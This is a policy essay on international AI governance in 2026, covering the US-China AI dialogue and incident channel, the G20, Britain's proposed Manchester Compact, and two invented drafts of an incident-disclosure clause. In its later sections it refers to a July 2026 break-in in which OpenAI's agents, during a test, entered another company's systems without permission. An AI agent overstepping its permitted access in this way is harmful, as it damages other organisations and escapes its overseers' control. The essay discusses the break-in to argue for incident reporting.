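*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' official texts, which differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The White House also said that both countries would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

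| Question | Dialogue | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | The two governments | The two governments |
| What is the act? | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Set up a channel for AI incidents |
| By when? | November 2026 for the next exchange | No date |
| Who checks? | Each government can see whether the other attends | Each government can see whether the channel exists |
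| What follows if the party does not do it? | Nothing | Nothing |

The channel is the more valuable of the two promises because it could pass on a warning during an emergency. But the governments did not say what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

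For the channel to work, companies would have to tell the federal government about incidents, which no federal law requires American developers to do. Most frontier models belong to companies, and a government can warn another country only about incidents it has heard of. The channel differs in this respect from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators have compared it. Governments control their own nuclear weapons, so they know when something has gone wrong with one.

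In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the governments still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. This list covers nearly all of the five questions but leaves out who would check, which is probably the hardest point for two rivals to agree on.

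The same commentary reported that the negotiators had run out of time in September and left the specifics for November. It also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could build trust and test a framework first because the federal government might move slowly.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, records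 an intention to draft an action plan for the whole relationship, but no new agreement on AI.

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Chen's forecast of toothless clauses has held up fairly well so far, although a channel that both sides used would prove him wrong.

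Other disputes could also disrupt the talks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports new friction over American restrictions on AI chips and a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, and Bessent has led it for the American side, so it could easily end if the truce collapses. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss the dialogue at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

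### How much the talks should attempt

American specialists disagree about what the dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that somewhat constrain China's AI development in return for modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism, with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and the theft of models.

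MacCarthy and Schonander consider both proposals too ambitious. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share their methods of testing for and reducing a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would make promises in exchange for the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel", and MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each country kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and the two leaders negotiated only when and how to announce it.

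MacCarthy and Schonander mainly argue that the United States and China do not trust each other enough to bargain. In a negotiation, China would ask for chips and the United States would press China to restrict its open models, whose weights anyone can download. Either demand could end the talks. In a technical exchange, both sides could work on the unsolved problem of keeping safeguards in place on open models, without the United States asking China to stop releasing them. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come later, after the two sides have built some confidence.

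Parallel action is weak because each side does only what it already wants to do. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation, with high compliance and little additional effect. It works for dangers that both governments would reduce anyway, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon. It does much less about the race between them, because a country that slows down loses its lead unless its rival slows down too. Experts who exchange information on testing cannot arrange the kind of simultaneous, verified pause that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they could support.

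A modest exchange of information still seems the right way to begin, because neither government could yet verify a limit on the other's models. But the incident channel already requires more than that. Officials have to agree on what counts as a serious incident before either side can expect a warning about one, so they have to negotiate a threshold, even if nobody calls it a red line. MacCarthy and Schonander leave some room for this by suggesting that the governments might promise to contact each other about urgent developments between meetings.

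China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

### The G20 ministers' statement

The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, and it usually adopts texts only when every member agrees. The United States held the presidency in 2026. On 2 September, G20 ministers ended a two-day meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with a consensus statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the statement's six pillars: policies that favour innovation, technology for opportunity and prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards,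 and investment in industry and supply chains.

None of the six pillars is about safety, although the G20's AI principles of 2019 included it. The closest pillar is the one on standards, since a technical standard can specify how to test a model. The ministers also agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which call on countries to fund basic research, help bring inventions to market and enable "trusted" adoption of technology. They address countries in general, so they amount to a declaration in favour of growth.

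Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that consensus in the G20 is "no small feat". That is true, and the group would probably find it even harder to agree on something more demanding.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. In September, before his first meeting with Trump as prime minister, Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. He argued that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

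On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

The four subjects are well chosen. Disclosure and independent checks address two of the weakest points in the earlier company promises, under which firms mostly judged themselves. But none of the four is a commitment yet, and each could become either an empty statement or a demanding rule.

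Britain has some grounds for claiming to be a neutral broker between the United States and China. It hosted the first AI summit, persuaded both countries to join the Bletchley Declaration, and coordinates the network of government institutes that test AI. But its position weakened in September, when the White House reportedly insisted on testing new American models before the British institute could see them. Britain will find it harder to convince China that it is neutral if it depends on the United States for access to the evidence.

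At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has acknowledged some of AI's risks but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". His administration does join international coalitions on its own terms. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth at Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

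Xi sounded much closer to Burnham when he said in Shenzhen that AI must remain under human control. Both leaders spoke eleven days before Burnham named the Compact, so neither was responding to it. Xi's statement also commits China to very little, because "human control" could mean that an engineer can switch a model off, that a person approves each important decision, or that a company limits how far AI can improve itself. Governments could all sign a statement about human control and mean different things by it.

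### The Dumfries House Principles

A few days after Burnham's speech, several AI companies signed a separate British text, the Dumfries House Principles. The process had begun about two months earlier, when King Charles III invited those involved to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British–American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

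Under the ten principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity, and one of the main goals is to protect the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are hard to break, because a company could release almost any model and argue that it was designed to be safe.

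All five companies that LaCasse names had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. The new principles are broader but contain less that anyone can check, so they probably add little to what these companies had already promised. They may help Burnham by showing that leading American developers accept human control and transparency as aims, which makes it slightly harder for the US government to argue that those aims would damage the industry.

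The deadlines that the White House agreed with major developers in the same week are more specific. The companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Still, outsiders will be able to ask in February which companies have set up a committee, whereas there is no date by which a company must be "honest by design".

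### One clause, drafted twice

Incident disclosure is a good test of what the Manchester Compact could become, because the break-in at Hugging Face showed why disclosure matters and existing laws contain some wording to build on. Both drafts below are invented.

In a declaration, the clause might read: "We recognise the importance of timely disclosure of serious AI incidents and will work together, as appropriate, to share lessons learned."

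As an implementation commitment, it might have four sentences:

- From 1 January 2028, each member will require frontier AI developers on its territory to notify a national office within 24 hours of discovering that a model has entered an outside computer system without permission, even if the model is unreleased and no harm has occurred.
- The national office will warn the other members within a further 24 hours.
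- Every three months, a review group from the members' AI safety institutes will publish the number of warnings from each member and a list of publicly known incidents that produced no warning.
- A member that does not explain a missing warning within 60 days will stop receiving warnings until it does.

| Question | Declaration | Implementation commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | "We" | Developers notify; national offices warn other members |
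| What is the act? | Share lessons, as appropriate | Report any unauthorised entry into an outside system |
| By when? | No date | 24 hours for each step, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who checks? | Nobody | A review group from the institutes |
| What follows if the party does not do it? | Nothing | Publication, then suspension from the warnings |

Although OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test during the July 2026 break-in, the implementation commitment would have required OpenAI to report it because the agents entered another company's systems. The declaration would not have required OpenAI or the American government to tell anyone.

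The deadlines also affect whether a warning arrives in time. The attack lasted about 60 hours. Two 24-hour steps take up to 48 hours, so other governments could have received a warning during the attack if OpenAI had discovered it within the first 12 hours. New York's 72-hour reporting limit would have been too long even if OpenAI had noticed the attack immediately. If OpenAI had discovered it later, the warning would mainly have helped other developers look for the same fault.

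The declaration needs only the agreement of the G20 leaders. It requires no new law or office and no cooperation from companies. China could sign it without changing anything, and the United States probably could too, since it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which also created no duties. People who want stricter rules would object, and their objection would be reasonable. Governments have favoured sharing information about AI risks since Bletchley, and another sentence supporting it could let them take credit for responding to the break-in without requiring anyone to report the next one.

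Many more people would have to agree to the implementation commitment. The United States would need either an act of Congress or a voluntary agreement with every major developer. The EU would have to clarify that its reporting rules cover experimental models. Britain would need its own law, but Burnham plans to settle international principles before introducing a bill. He could avoid this conflict by preparing the bill while he negotiates. China would have to let foreign experts question its record, and the review group would need new members because China does not belong to the existing network of institutes.

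Even apart from Trump's general opposition to global rules, the American government would have the strongest reason to refuse. If incidents occur in proportion to computing power, which is a rough guess, the UN panel's figures imply that about 75 of every 100 warnings would come from the United States, 15 from China and 10 from everyone else. The United States would disclose 75 incidents and learn about 25, while China would disclose 15 and learn about 85. Suspension would therefore hurt the United States least, although it would owe the most warnings. Publishing the missing incidents might put more pressure on American companies than suspending their government would.

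American officials could also object that an early warning might reveal a flaw to a rival before anyone has fixed it. The drafters could meet much of this objection by limiting the first warning to the type of incident, the systems at risk and how to protect them, and leaving the technical details for a later report, after the flaw is fixed.

Companies would worry about lawsuits. California is suing OpenAI over the break-in, and a lawyer might advise a developer to investigate slowly and write down as little as possible. Governments could promise not to use the warning as evidence against a company that reported on time. Prosecutors could still prove the same facts with other evidence. This would somewhat weaken the penalty for careless developers, but few companies will report promptly if they are punished for doing so.

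Open models are a particular difficulty for China. Most of its leading developers let anyone download their models, so a user in another country could modify one and lose control of it without the developer finding out. The draft covers only what developers discover. Extending it to everyone who runs a powerful model would cover such cases, but it would also require reports from thousands of firms and universities that have no one to write them.

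Britain could try to avoid these objections by starting with willing countries, as groups of states did with their joint pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits. But a group without the United States and China would cover only about 10 percent of the computing power. It could still agree on a common form and a list of national offices, which the larger powers could adopt later.

Starting from the channel that Trump and Xi have already agreed to create may be more promising. If their officials agree on a definition of a serious incident, Burnham could propose that the G20 adopt it and that both governments also send their warnings to the other members. The US and China would then each be extending a promise they had already made, which is easier to defend at home than a new set of global rules. The two governments may not finish the definition, so Britain should have its own draft ready.
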